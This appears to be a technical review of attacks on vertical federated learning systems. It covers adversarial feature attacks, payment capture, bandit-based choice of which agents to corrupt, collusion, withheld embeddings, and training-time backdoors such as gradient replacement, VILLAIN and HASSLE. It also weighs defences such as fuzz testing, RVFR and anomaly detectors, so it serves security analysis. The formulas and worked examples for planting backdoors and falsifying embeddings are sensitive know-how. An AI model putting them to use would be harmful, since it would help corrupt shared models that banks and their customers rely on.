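Finding 20 willing customers doesn't seem hard for a company with many thousands, but getting enough predictions about them is harder. The attacker needs new predictions for the same people each time it changes its input, and a bank might notice 20 customers who keep applying for loans under nearly identical accounts. Pang and colleagues concede that participants who investigate their users' data could uncover the scheme. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* rejects the whole assumption as impractical because the queries would alert the service provider and other parties' inputs are hard to obtain. Tan and colleagues also call access to the model's outputs unrealistic.

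Pang and colleagues reply that the attacker can manage with much less information. They replaced the planted records with 20 invented ones, drawing the values at random from the range of each of the other agent's features. With bounded mutation and the 95% threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 33.9% to 15.5% on MNIST, from 40.0% to 14.9% on NUS-WIDE and from 91.3% to 69.3% on CIFAR-10. It hardly changed on the credit data. The method would fail if the attacker knew nothing about the other agents' data.

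The loan model shows why knowing the range of the other agents' values can be enough. Agent 3 only needs to know that the others never send less than $-2$ to be sure that any value above 4 will override them, however often they send $-2$.

The test with invented records only partly resolves the objection. The attacker no longer needs to know any real customer's data, but it still needs the system's output for each invented record. To get that output, somebody would have to enter the records into the other agent's system, or the attacker would need a good copy of the model.

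Later attacks supply that copy by training a surrogate model. PGAC trains its surrogate on labelled images from another source and uses it to compute both the loss and the saliency. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues) extends the method to graphs. Its attack, SGAC, reached the target label on 81% to 86% of samples in three datasets without queries or other agents' records, compared with 92% to 98% for an attacker that had the real data. These are percentages of individual predictions, so they are comparable to the 85.8% average on MNIST but not to the 33.9%. On this evidence, an attacker with suitable labelled data from elsewhere does not need planted records.

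### Payments based on contribution

An agent can gain from dominance even if it doesn't care what the prediction is. Pang and colleagues assume that agents receive money for each prediction according to how important their data was to it. An agent that makes every other agent's data irrelevant would then collect nearly the whole payment.

The software the researchers tested has no payment module, so they estimated each agent's share of the payment from its saliency. With honest inputs on NUS-WIDE, the two agents would have earned 49% and 51%. With dominating inputs, the attacker's share rose to 86%. On MNIST it rose from 43% to 83%, and on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 75%.

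Whether the attacker profits depends on how the contract measures importance. One method replaces an agent's data with another customer's and checks whether the prediction changes. If agent 3 sends 5 in the loan model, replacing the other agents' numbers never changes the decision, so agent 3 would get all the money. But if the contract divides the money by gradients, each agent gets a third regardless of what agent 3 sends, because adding a little to any of the three numbers has the same effect on the probability. The same should hold for any logistic regression, where the weights fix the agents' shares. This makes the paper's estimate for the credit data, a rise from 46% to 86%, hard to explain.

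Many contracts would not reward dominance. Huang and colleagues describe a fee per query as the usual arrangement, and that fee stays the same whether or not the data matters. *A Survey on Contribution Evaluation in Vertical Federated Learning* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists 22 methods for measuring contributions, only six of which measure them while the trained model makes predictions. The rest measure contributions before or during training, which ends before the attack. Two of the six are based on the model's performance, so an agent that causes bad loans could lose money once borrowers default. Payment capture is therefore a danger mainly where a contract pays for influence on each prediction without checking whether the prediction was right.

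### Fuzz testing as a check for weaknesses

The companies that run a system can search for dominating inputs before an attacker does. Pang and colleagues adapted fuzz testing, a method from software security in which a tool feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Their tool keeps an altered input if the change lowers the other agents' saliency, then alters that input further.

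The agents have to cooperate but don't have to exchange records. Each computes its own saliency and shares it as a single number between 0 and 1. The tool starts from 500 or 1,000 ordinary inputs and alters each one 20 times per round, within the limits of bounded mutation. If a change leads to the target label, the tool strengthens the features that matter most to the prediction. If it doesn't, the tool weakens some of them.

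The tool found 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours, 1,689 at the 95% threshold and 631 at 99%. This total may count some inputs twice, since any input that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one. Finding so many still shows that the weakness is common in these systems. A search that found none would be weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker might start from other inputs or ignore the limits on realistic values.

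Developers can retrain the model on the dominating inputs they find. In a small trial, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on dominating inputs they had already generated. Afterwards, 35.8% of those inputs still dominated on MNIST and 6.0% on CIFAR-10, and the models lost almost no accuracy. The researchers did not measure how easily an attacker could find new dominating inputs. Fine-tuning works by giving the other agents more influence, which would also help any of them that later turned dishonest.

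Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave little protection. On MNIST, it reduced the white-box success rate of bounded mutation at the 95% threshold from 34.5% to 33.4%. Training on inputs made by SGAC lowered that attack's success by up to 24.35%, but it also lowered accuracy on honest data by an average of 18.65%. A variant not seen in training still succeeded more than 81% of the time.

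## Which agents an attacker gains most by controlling

A dishonest company attacks through the one agent it already controls. But an outsider who alters messages on their way to the server, or an intruder in a sensor network, can choose which agents to corrupt, and some choices give far more control over the prediction than others.

### Unequal influence

An agent whose numbers the server weights heavily can still contribute little to honest predictions. Suppose agent 3's number has a weight of 10 but normally stays between $-0.01$ and $0.01$. It never moves an honest score by more than 0.1, but if agent 3 sends 1, it adds 10 to the score. Cui and colleagues describe a common measure of contribution, the Shapley value, which averages the difference an agent makes when it joins each possible group of the others. Agent 3's Shapley value would be close to zero if it were calculated on honest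 data. Agent 3 would be nearly harmless if the server rejected numbers outside their usual range, so the best agent to corrupt depends partly on what the server checks.

An agent also has influence if it holds information that no other agent has. In *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2023) divided the CIFAR-10 photos between two parties. A model that party 1 trained alone was 62.84% accurate, while a joint model that also used party 2's data was 74.53% accurate. When party 2 stopped sending embeddings and the server used zeros instead, the joint model's accuracy fell to 51.24%, well below that of party 1's own model. The researchers attribute this drop to co-adaptation, meaning that the top model had learned to rely heavily on particular numbers from particular parties.

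An agent's importance to ordinary predictions matters more in some attacks than in others. Qiu and colleagues classified Android apps using one agent with a table of permissions and another with the apps' text descriptions. The replay attack, which reuses a real embedding, succeeded every time when the attacker controlled the table agent, but only 22.05% of the time when the attacker controlled the text agent. The generation attack, which searches for a stronger embedding, succeeded every time with either agent. The attacker had also tampered with training in these tests, which probably increased the text agent's influence.

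If an attacker can corrupt several agents, the best pair may not be the two that are strongest individually. Suppose the bank clips every embedding to $[-1, 1]$. Agents 1 and 2 hold copies of the same credit history, and the server counts only the more favourable of the two:

$$s = 3\max(h_1, h_2) + 2h_3 - 2$$

An applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$ has a score of $-7$. Agent 1 or agent 2 alone can raise it to $-1$, but agent 3 alone can raise it only to $-3$. Agents 1 and 2 together still reach only $-1$, because their information overlaps. Agents 1 and 3 together reach $3$, so the bank approves the loan.

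### Finding the perturbation and the set of agents

The attacker in Yao and colleagues' paper can alter the messages of at most $C$ of the $M$ agents and doesn't know in advance which set of agents works best. In each round, it picks a set, uses it to attack a batch of samples and sees what share of the attacks succeed. The inner problem is to find a good perturbation for a given set, and the outer problem is to choose the set.

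For the inner problem, the attacker uses natural evolution strategies, a way of estimating a gradient from random trial changes. It draws $n$ random vectors $\delta_j$ from a normal distribution, shrinks them by a factor $\sigma$ and adds each one in turn to its current perturbation $\eta$. It then queries the server and weights each vector by the loss that results:

$$\nabla L(\eta) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j\, L(\eta + \sigma\delta_j)$$

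Half of the vectors are the negatives of the other half, which makes the estimate more efficient.

Suppose the attacker controls agents 2 and 3 in the original loan model, where the score is the sum of the three embeddings. It uses the negative of the score as its loss, sets $\sigma$ to 0.1 and draws $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -1)$. The first vector raises $h_2$ by 0.1 and $h_3$ by 0.05, so the loss falls by 0.15. The second raises the loss by 0.05, and the negatives of the two vectors have the opposite effects. The formula gives $(-0.625, -0.625)$, so the attacker raises $h_2$ and $h_3$ equally, which is the right direction because they have equal weights in the score.

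Changing one number at a time would also take four queries here, but it is impractical for long embeddings. In Yao and colleagues' test on film reviews, each agent's embedding has 512 numbers. Measuring the slope for two agents one number at a time would take 2,048 queries, more than the 2,000 the server allows per review. Random trials give a rougher estimate from far fewer queries, so the attacker can update its perturbation many times.

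For the outer problem, Yao and colleagues treat each possible set as one arm of a multi-armed bandit. The name refers to a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one without wasting many coins on the others. Here, pulling an arm means attacking one batch through one set of agents, and the payout is the share of attacks that succeed. The number of arms is

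$$N = \binom{M}{C} = \frac{M!}{C!\,(M-C)!}$$

There are 21 ways to choose two of seven agents, 120 ways to choose two of 16, and 3,276 ways to choose three of 28.

Thompson sampling is a standard method for such problems. The attacker keeps each set's average success rate and the number of times $n_k$ it has tried that set. Before each round, it draws a random number for each set from a normal distribution with the set's average and a variance of $1/(n_k+1)$, then plays the set with the highest draw. Suppose one pair averages 60% after 99 tries and another averages 50% after three. The second pair still gets the higher draw about 42% of the time, because its average is very uncertain after only three tries. As the tries accumulate, the draws settle near the averages and the attacker mostly plays the best set.

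This exploration takes a long time with thousands of sets, so Yao and colleagues' version, E-TS, narrows the list. Each time the attacker plays a set, it records that set's highest success rate so far. It stops trying the set if the average of these records is below the leading set's average. If a pair scores 20%, 35% and 30%, the attacker records 20%, 35% and 35%, which average 30%. If the leading pair averages 60%, the attacker drops this one. The remaining sets are called "competitive". The attacker updates the list every round, so a dropped set can return if the leader's average falls.

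The method's regret is the total success the attacker gives up by not using the best set from the start. If $D$ of the $N$ sets are competitive, Yao and colleagues prove that the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$D \cdot O(\log T) + (N-D) \cdot O(1)$$

The attacker's regret from each competitive set grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the regret from each of the other sets stops growing. A logarithm grows slowly, only doubling between 1,000 rounds and a million. Under plain Thompson sampling, the regret from all $N$ sets grows logarithmically.

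The proof assumes that each set's success rate follows a fixed distribution and that the attacker tries every set at least twice in a warm-up period. With 120 pairs, the warm-up takes at least 240 rounds. The bound compares the attacker only with the best available set, which may be weak.

### Results on six datasets

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on two tabular datasets, two image datasets, a set of photos described by six kinds of measurement, and a set of film reviews. Each system had 6 to 10 agents. By default, the attacker could corrupt two agents, query each sample up to 2,000 times and change each embedding value by up to 30% of the embeddings' range, but the main targeted test on FashionMNIST allowed only 15%.

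Targeted attacks succeeded on 38% to 99% of samples, depending on the dataset, and untargeted attacks on 41% to 99%. The best pair of agents outperformed the others by a large margin. An attacker who picked a random pair each round did consistently worse than one who controlled the best pair. Plain Thompson sampling and E-TS both approached the best pair's success rate, and E-TS did so sooner.

On FashionMNIST, the best pair to control was agents 1 and 7. Each of the seven agents held a strip of the image, so if the strips run in order, these two held opposite edges. An attacker who guessed from the amount of visible clothing would probably have chosen the middle. E-TS first settled on a weaker pair and chose agents 1 and 7 consistently only after 140 rounds. With 128 images per round and up to 2,000 queries per image, those 140 rounds could take almost 36 million queries.

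Raising $C$ increased the success rate and reduced the number of queries needed to succeed on half of the samples. A larger $C$ doesn't always make the search harder, because seven agents form 35 sets of three but only seven sets of six, and any two different sets of six share five agents.

For a fixed $C$, the attacker needed more queries with ten agents than with seven, which Yao and colleagues attribute to each agent having fewer features. Qiu and colleagues kept the attacker's share of the features at 10% and divided the rest among more parties. Their attacks did not weaken and sometimes became stronger, perhaps because no single honest party dominated the prediction any longer. Adding agents therefore protects a system only if it also reduces the attacker's share.

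### Can an attacker query one sample 2,000 times?

Yao and colleagues' protocol allows repeats in case a transmission fails. An honest agent would normally resend the same numbers, but this attacker sends different ones each time, so a server that compared the repeats would detect the changes. Allowing three attempts instead of 2,000 would still accommodate most failures.

Many applications also leave no time for so many queries. If each query took a tenth of a second, 2,000 would take more than three minutes, which is too long for a card purchase. Huang and colleagues expect slow attacks to congest the system, so their attacker prepares its perturbation in advance. Repeated queries are also unlikely for loans, because people can often apply only once in a given period, but they are more plausible with sensors. A phone that sends an embedding every second while its owner sits still produces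 2,000 nearly identical samples in 33 minutes.

Only the inner problem requires repeated queries on one sample. The bandit uses only the success rate of each set of agents, which the attacker can estimate from different samples with one query each. An attacker could prepare false embeddings by another method, try them through different sets on ordinary customers, and use the best set when the paying client applies. Yao and colleagues did not test this combination, and the attacker would still have to see the outcomes.

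### Agents that collude

Several dishonest companies working together could achieve the same as an outsider who corrupts several channels. *CoPur*'s threat models allow for such cooperation, but most newer research on prediction-time attacks, including the papers by Huang and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, considers a single attacker. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) studies colluding agents, but these agents pool their guesses about the labels before training begins.

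In a linear model, colluding agents only have to agree on the label they want. Each one pushes the score as far as it can toward that label, and the effects add up. A neural network may require closer coordination. If the server uses only the lower of $h_2$ and $h_3$, and both are $-1$, the agents can raise the score only by raising both values.

The formula for natural evolution strategies suggests that colluding agents could coordinate without sharing customer data, so companies that cannot legally share records could still attack together. To estimate the gradient for its own embedding, an agent needs only its own random changes and the resulting loss, which every agent can calculate if the server broadcasts the probabilities. The agents would only have to agree on a label and make their trial changes during the same queries.

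### Missing embeddings

An attacker who controls an agent can also make it send nothing. In *CoPur*, Liu and colleagues write that this attack "alone is not very effective". Their systems had four or ten agents, so the server still received most of the embeddings when one agent sent nothing. Sun and colleagues' model lost 23 points of accuracy when one of its two parties stopped sending embeddings, so the attack can do serious damage in the small systems that companies typically use.

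The damage also depends on how the server handles the gap. Valdeira, Wang and Chi (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference*, divided CIFAR-10 images among four agents and left out embeddings at random. These are the accuracies of models trained on complete data:

| When an embedding is missing, the system | None missing | Each missing 10% of the time | Each missing 50% of the time |
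|---|---|---|---|
| guesses at random | 89.7% | 60.5% | 11.6% |
| replaces it with zeros | 89.4% | 88.1% | 81.8% |
| averages the embeddings that arrive | 91.5% | 90.5% | 83.8% |

The system that guesses at random represents the standard design, which needs every embedding. A single agent can therefore stop it from working by sending nothing, even if that agent has little influence on the predictions. The other two systems were trained with some embeddings missing. In Sun and colleagues' tests, such training improved accuracy by more than 8% after a party left.

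These figures may understate what an attacker could do, because the embeddings went missing at random. A dishonest agent can choose to stay silent only when its evidence would hurt the paying client, and then blame the network. An outsider can also block messages even when authenticated encryption prevents it from forging them.

Training a model to handle missing embeddings does not necessarily protect it from false ones, because the model may still rely heavily on an agent's embedding when it receives one.

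## How these attacks differ from training-time backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and activates later with a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, so tests on ordinary data don't reveal the backdoor. Liu, Lou and colleagues point out that in vertical federated learning, an attacker can change a prediction without preparing anything in training, because every agent takes part in prediction. A backdoor can still be useful, because it may let the attacker change a prediction with a much smaller perturbation.

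Suppose agent 3's embedding in the loan model has a second number, $t$, which is 0 for every customer, and the server learns a weight $w$ for it:

$$s = h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + w\,t$$

With honest training, $w$ never matters. To plant a backdoor, an attacker sets $t$ to 1 for some past customers who repaid their loans. The server's model learns to link $t = 1$ with repayment, and $w$ rises, say from 0 to 4. When a paying client with honest embeddings $(-1,-1,-1)$ applies, agent 3 sends its honest $-1$ with $t = 1$. The score is $-3 + 4 = 1$, so the bank approves the loan. Without the backdoor, agent 3 would have to raise $h_3$ by more than 3 to get the loan approved.

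The attacker has to mark customers who repaid, but only the bank knows who they are. If the attacker marked customers at random, those who defaulted would push the weight $w$ down while those who repaid pushed it up, and it would stay near zero.

### Planting a backdoor without the labels

In some systems, an agent can work out the labels from the gradients it receives. In the original loan model, the gradient that agent 3 receives for $h_3$ is $p - y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of repayment and $y$ is 1 for a customer who repaid and 0 for one who didn't. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, a negative gradient means that the customer repaid. Liu, Yi and Chen (2020), in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*, show that the same method works with more than two labels if the server only adds up the embeddings and converts the totals into probabilities.

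A neural network on the server hides the sign, so the same paper proposes a gradient-replacement attack that needs only one label. The attacker must know one training sample that belongs to the target class. It stores the gradient $g_{rec}$ that the server returns for this sample. Whenever a sample with the trigger comes up in training, the attacker discards the gradient it receives and updates its bottom model with

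$$\gamma \, g_{rec} \cdot \frac{\partial h_a}{\partial \theta_a}$$

where $h_a$ is its embedding of the triggered sample, $\theta_a$ stands for the parameters of its bottom model and $\gamma$ is an amplification factor, 10 in most of the experiments. The bottom model gradually learns to give triggered samples embeddings like those of the target class.

If the server trained on the altered embeddings with their true labels, its network would learn to map them to the correct labels, undoing the attack. The attacker therefore sends random numbers very close to zero for triggered samples during training, and sends its bottom model's real output only after training ends.

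Liu, Yi and Chen tested the attack on the NUS-WIDE photos. One agent held the image features and the malicious agent held the text features. The trigger was a value of 1 in the last text feature, which occurred in only 152 of 60,000 training photos. Most of those 152 photos showed animals, and the attacker wanted the model to label them "buildings". The attack succeeded both with and without a trainable network on the server. On MNIST, where the trigger was four white pixels, the attack failed when the server had a trainable network.

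Encrypting the messages does not prevent the replacement. Liu and Zou (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, found that an attacker can directly replace one encrypted gradient with another. They could block the attack with an autoencoder that disguises the labels, which reduced accuracy less than existing defences did.

### VILLAIN

*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor that the server's own model learns. The attacker again starts with one known sample of the target class, but uses it to find others. The attacker first sends the honest embedding of an unlabelled sample and notes the size of the gradient that comes back. The next time that sample appears, the attacker sends the known sample's embedding instead. If the gradient stays small, the substitution did not disturb the prediction, so the two samples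 probably have the same label.

The loan model shows the effect even if agent 3 ignores the gradient's sign. Suppose agent 3 knows that one customer, whose embedding is $+1$, repaid. For a customer at $(-1,-1,-1)$ who defaulted, substituting $+1$ raises the size of the gradient almost sixfold, from 0.047 to 0.269. For a customer at $(1, 1, 0.8)$ who repaid, the same substitution lowers it from 0.057 to 0.047. VILLAIN's attacker also trains a small classifier on the results to choose which samples to test next, since too many substitutions would disturb training.

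Once it has enough samples of the target class, the attacker adds a pattern to some of their embeddings:

$$\hat h_a = h_a + M \otimes (\beta\Delta)$$

The mask $M$ selects the positions where honest embeddings vary most, and $\otimes$ multiplies position by position. The pattern $\Delta$ alternates two positive values with two negative ones, each as large as the average standard deviation in those positions. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the trigger changes the selected values by less than half their usual spread, which makes it hard to spot. During training, the attacker randomly leaves out parts of the pattern and varies its strength so that the server's model does not depend on an exact copy. The attacker also raises its learning rate to gain more influence on the joint model.

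Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN on four image datasets and two financial ones, usually with two agents that each held half of the features. The attacker altered 1% of its training embeddings. The attack succeeded on 92.8% of samples from ImageNette, a set of everyday photos, and on 97.8% to 100% of samples from the other datasets. Accuracy on honest data fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The attack weakened as the number of agents grew, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.6% with four agents to 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with 16.

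Two later papers had much less success with VILLAIN. Liu, Lou and colleagues tested it in a four-agent system and measured a success rate of 7.9% on CIFAR-10, but almost 100% on advertisement clicks, which have only two labels. *HASSLE* (2025) tested the label inference separately from the rest of the attack. On CIFAR-10, 15.4% of the samples that VILLAIN picked out belonged to the target class, compared with 96.1% in the original paper and the 10% expected from guessing.

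*HASSLE* attributes this to the server's neural network, which may return a small gradient after a substitution even when the labels differ. Label inference probably also explains part of the 7.9%. All the attacks in that comparison inferred CIFAR-10 labels with only about 21% accuracy, so the researchers may have given them all the same inference method. VILLAIN's trigger may work well for an attacker who knows which samples to mark, but finding those samples seems harder than the original results suggest.

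### The two attacks point by point

| | Backdoor | Adversarial feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | In training, and usually again at prediction time | At prediction time |
| Trained model | Altered | Unchanged |
| Fixed trigger | Yes | No, the false embedding can differ for each sample |
| Access at prediction time | Enough to insert the trigger | Control of an agent's record or embedding |
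| Retraining on clean data | Can remove the weakness | Leaves the weakness in place |
| Traces | In the training messages, the model and the triggered predictions | In the false embeddings and any preparatory queries |

With a training-time backdoor, the attacker doesn't always need to control an agent at prediction time. In Liu, Yi and Chen's experiment, the trigger is part of the photo's text data, and the corrupted bottom model responds to it automatically. Bai and colleagues also tried small triggers in the raw data, which succeeded more than 98% of the time on five of their six datasets. A corrupt employee of the financial-technology firm could plant such a backdoor and then leave. If the trigger were a holding of exactly seven shares in some obscure company, any loan applicant who knew about it could activate the backdoor by buying seven shares. An adversarial feature attack requires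 somebody to falsify the agent's data or embedding each time.

Backdoors also differ in which model they alter. Gradient replacement mostly changes the attacker's own bottom model. This adds little if the attacker still controls its embeddings at prediction time, because it could store the known sample's embedding and send that instead, much as in the replay attack. VILLAIN trains the server's model to respond to a pattern that would otherwise be meaningless, which the attacker could not do after training.

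Whether retraining removes such a backdoor depends on how the server does it. In the loan model, the gradient for the planted weight is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,t$$

which is zero for every clean sample, because $t$ is then 0. The bank could continue training on clean data for years and $w$ would still be 4. It would have to start again from scratch or use weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights a little at each step. In a real network the trigger shares its positions with ordinary information, so further training would probably wear it down to some extent.

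The bank also can't be sure of having clean data, and the malicious agent takes part in the retraining and can plant the backdoor again. Hu, Chen and Wang write in *FILTER* that defending against backdoors in vertical learning is difficult partly because the server doesn't control the whole model. The server can still prune its own part by removing the artificial neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Bai and colleagues found that VILLAIN survived moderate pruning, while heavier pruning also damaged ordinary predictions.

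Clean retraining does not prevent an adversarial feature attack, because the new model will again rely on agent 3's embedding. It may even help the attacker. Liu, Lou and colleagues found that their attack succeeded more often after more rounds of honest training, because the attacker's embeddings then separated the classes more clearly.

An adversarial feature attack can also leave fewer traces. A bank that stored its training messages could search them for VILLAIN's repeated pattern. If agent 3 was honest in training, those messages contain no evidence of an attack, and the bank can examine only the embeddings sent for predictions. The generation attack is easier to trace than most because the attacker sends hundreds of false embeddings while preparing the one it will use.

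### What RVFR's experiment measured

In *RVFR*, Liu and colleagues propose a single defence against both kinds of attack, but their experiment mainly tests it against a backdoor. They repeated the gradient-replacement attack on NUS-WIDE with two agents and with four, one of them malicious. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered photos that the system labels "buildings", so lower is better for the defender.

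| Defence | Main task, two agents | Backdoor, two agents | Main task, four agents | Backdoor, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 99.3% | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Noise on gradients | 82.4% | 35.3% | 85.3% | 31.7% |
| Sending only large gradients | 84.4% | 23.5% | 86.2% | 12.7% |
| RVFR | 86.2% | 9.5% | 83.5% | 3.6% |

With two agents, RVFR was clearly the best defence, since it stopped most of the attacks and kept almost all of the accuracy. With four agents, the choice is less obvious, because RVFR's backdoor accuracy was 9.1 points lower than that of sending only large gradients, but its main-task accuracy was also 2.7 points lower. Liu, Yi and Chen's test set has 40,000 photos, of which 102 carry the trigger. If *RVFR* used the same test set, the attack succeeded on about nine fewer triggered photos with RVFR, but RVFR made about 1,080 more errors overall.

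Backdoor accuracy also does not measure whether the defended system predicts correctly. If the system labels a photo of an animal "water", the defence counts as successful even though the prediction is wrong. The undefended system's drop from 99.3% to 49.3% has two possible causes. Liu and colleagues point to the additional honest agents, but the malicious agent also held only 500 text features in the larger system, half as many as before.

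The results provide little evidence about embeddings that an attacker chooses freely. At prediction time, the malicious agent sent the output of its corrupted bottom model, which it had trained to imitate one known photo of a building. It did not search for embeddings that would fool the finished top model, let alone also get past the defence. By contrast, the attack from *CoPur* that optimises embeddings after training cut an undefended system's robust accuracy to 4.5% on the same kind of photos. The two measures are not directly comparable, but an attack that gets only about half of the triggered photos classified as buildings is evidently far from the worst case.

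RVFR also intervenes at several stages. The server trains with each agent separately, cleans the training embeddings, and estimates the honest joint embedding again before each prediction. The experiment measures only the combined effect of these steps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the last one. Defending against an adversarial feature attack after honest training would depend on that step alone.

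### Attacks that use both training and prediction

Several attacks both tamper with training and send carefully chosen embeddings at prediction time. A practical way to classify them is by how often they would succeed if no one had tampered with training.

*HASSLE* is mainly a backdoor by this test, even though its attacker optimises an adversarial embedding. The attacker finds target-class samples by comparing the directions of their gradients with that of one known sample. For the rest of training, it replaces the embeddings of these samples with a single false one and uses the returned gradients to improve it. The server supplies real gradients toward the target label, which an attacker at prediction time never receives. But the other agents are sending honest embeddings of target-class samples, so the gradients don't show how to overcome agents whose data point to another label. *HASSLE*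 acknowledges that the attack therefore works mainly because the server's model has learned the false embedding. With two agents, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on four datasets and 85% of the time on CIFAR-100.

The *HASSLE* attacker also trains its bottom model on its own unlabelled data before joint training, so that the server will rely on it more. An honest agent might do the same to make its data more useful.

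*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, also from 2025, describes an ordinary backdoor with several attackers. Compromised devices share their features with their neighbours and vote on which samples belong to the target class. They either split one trigger among themselves or each plant a small trigger of their own. Because they infer the labels without the server's gradients, adding noise to those gradients is a less effective defence. The attack's success rate was 30% higher than those of earlier backdoors, and it rose further when more of the devices could communicate with one another.

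Qiu and colleagues combine the two kinds of attack more evenly. Their attacks work after honest training, but the attacker can also add a "poisoning phase". Partway through training, the attacker adds the same random noise to its embeddings of 1% of the target-class samples (50 images on CIFAR-10). The top model learns to associate the noise with the target class and becomes more sensitive to the attacker's embedding. After training, the generation attack starts its search from the noise instead of from zeros.

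When the attacker held half of the CIFAR-10 features, poisoning raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%, and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%. The noise alone rarely worked as a trigger. When the attacker held 30% of the features, it succeeded almost 0% of the time, and only a little over 10% of the time after the attacker had poisoned 9% of the target-class samples. On the advertisement-click and film-review data, however, the noise alone often succeeded if the attacker held more than half of the features, so the same procedure had planted a real backdoor.

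On CIFAR-10, the poisoned generation attack is best described as an adversarial feature attack strengthened by poisoning. If the bank discovered the poisoning and trained a new model without it, it could expect the attack's success rate to fall from over 90% to nearly 60%.

The standard "triggerless backdoor" of Liu, Lou and colleagues needs no tampering, so it is an adversarial feature attack despite its name. The researchers also tested variants in which the attacker does interfere with training. In one, it adds layers to its own bottom model, and in another it uses a higher learning rate than the other agents. The table compares these variants with Qiu and colleagues' attacks, all on CIFAR-10:

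| Attack | What the attacker changes in training | Success without the change | Success with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Adds noise to 50 embeddings | nearly 60% | over 90% |
| Replay | Adds noise to 50 embeddings | 30% | 47% |
| Triggerless | Adds one layer to its bottom model | 85.1% | 99.7% |
| Triggerless | Uses 100 times the others' learning rate | 50.6% | 98.0% |

The last two rows have different starting points because the experiments used different training settings. Neither variant plants a trigger, but both give the attacker's embeddings more influence on the prediction, which is also the purpose of Qiu and colleagues' poisoning phase. The server would have difficulty preventing either variant because it cannot see an agent's bottom model or check the agent's learning rate. Part of the gain from the extra layer may come from a better bottom model, because attack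 success also rose to 92.3% when every agent added a layer.

Calling the standard attack a backdoor could lead a bank to choose the wrong defence. Liu, Lou and colleagues tried two defences designed for real backdoors. One prunes suspicious neurons from the server's model, and the other looks for poisoned training samples and makes the model unlearn them. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 84.5% of the time against the first and 84.1% against the second, compared with 85.1% without any defence, because there was no planted behaviour to remove. When the same researchers limited embedding size at prediction time, the success rate fell to 36.5%.

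## Detecting false embeddings and auditing the agents that send them

A server can store the embeddings that agents send during training and reject later ones that look unusual. In Tan and colleagues' system, the server joins the agents' embeddings, computes a prediction and runs an anomaly detector on both. If the detector's score crosses a threshold, the server returns a rejection label instead of the prediction.

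### Density and reconstruction error

Kernel density estimation measures how many past embeddings lie close to a new one. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) applied it to the last hidden layer of ordinary neural networks, with a separate estimate for each class. In the version in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020), the score of an embedding $h$ with predicted label $t$ is

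$$D_t(h) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{h' \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h - h'\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $X_t$ is the set of past embeddings with label $t$. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly a neighbour's contribution fades with distance. The server rejects the embedding if the score is too low.

For the bottom model that outputs the shares of a customer's bills paid on time and paid late, suppose the server has stored $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$, and $\sigma$ is 0.2. An honest embedding of $(0.8, 0.2)$ scores 0.41, while the impossible $(1, 1)$ scores about 0.000001.

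An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If it is trained only on honest embeddings, it usually rebuilds embeddings similar to those well and other embeddings badly. The server scores each embedding by the squared difference between it and its reconstruction, and rejects embeddings with high scores.

In the same example, an autoencoder could learn that the two shares always add up to 1, so one number is enough to store both. It would rebuild $(0.8, 0.2)$ exactly but turn $(1, 1)$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$, an error of 0.5. It might also rebuild $(3, -2)$ exactly, although a share must be between 0 and 1. Density estimation would reject that embedding because no past customer's embedding is near it.

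Using a separate detector for each class is stricter than using one for all classes. In the three-agent loan model, a joint embedding of $(-1,-1,3)$ leads to an approval, so the server compares it with the joint embeddings of past approved applicants. A single detector would also have to accept embeddings that are normal for refused applicants. The server doesn't know a new applicant's true label, so it chooses the detector by the predicted label.

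### A budget that follows the shape of the data

A detector's threshold is in effect a magnitude budget that the server has learned from data. Clipping restricts every customer's numbers to the same fixed interval, but a detector allows larger changes in some directions than in others. If a customer's honest embedding is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the density detector above would accept $(0.9, 0.1)$ but reject $(0.9, 0.9)$ at any reasonable threshold, even though both change each number by 0.4.

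The accepted embedding is false for this customer but would be true for a more punctual one, so a detector that checks one agent's embeddings separately cannot identify it as false. The detector still weakens the attack, because the attacker can no longer send evidence stronger than any real customer's.

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* notes that density estimation easily finds samples far from the class they imitate but may miss those very close to it. Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that attacks can keep high success rates against density and autoencoder detectors.

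A tighter threshold, like a tighter size limit, also rejects more honest customers. Liu, Lou and colleagues point out that new customers may differ from those in the training data, and that some honest but unusual samples fall outside the expected range. The loan applicant with the recent default, at $(-5, 1, 1)$, could easily be one of them.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, ten of them with false embeddings. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the honest applications raises about 109 alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

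### VFLIP and voting between agents

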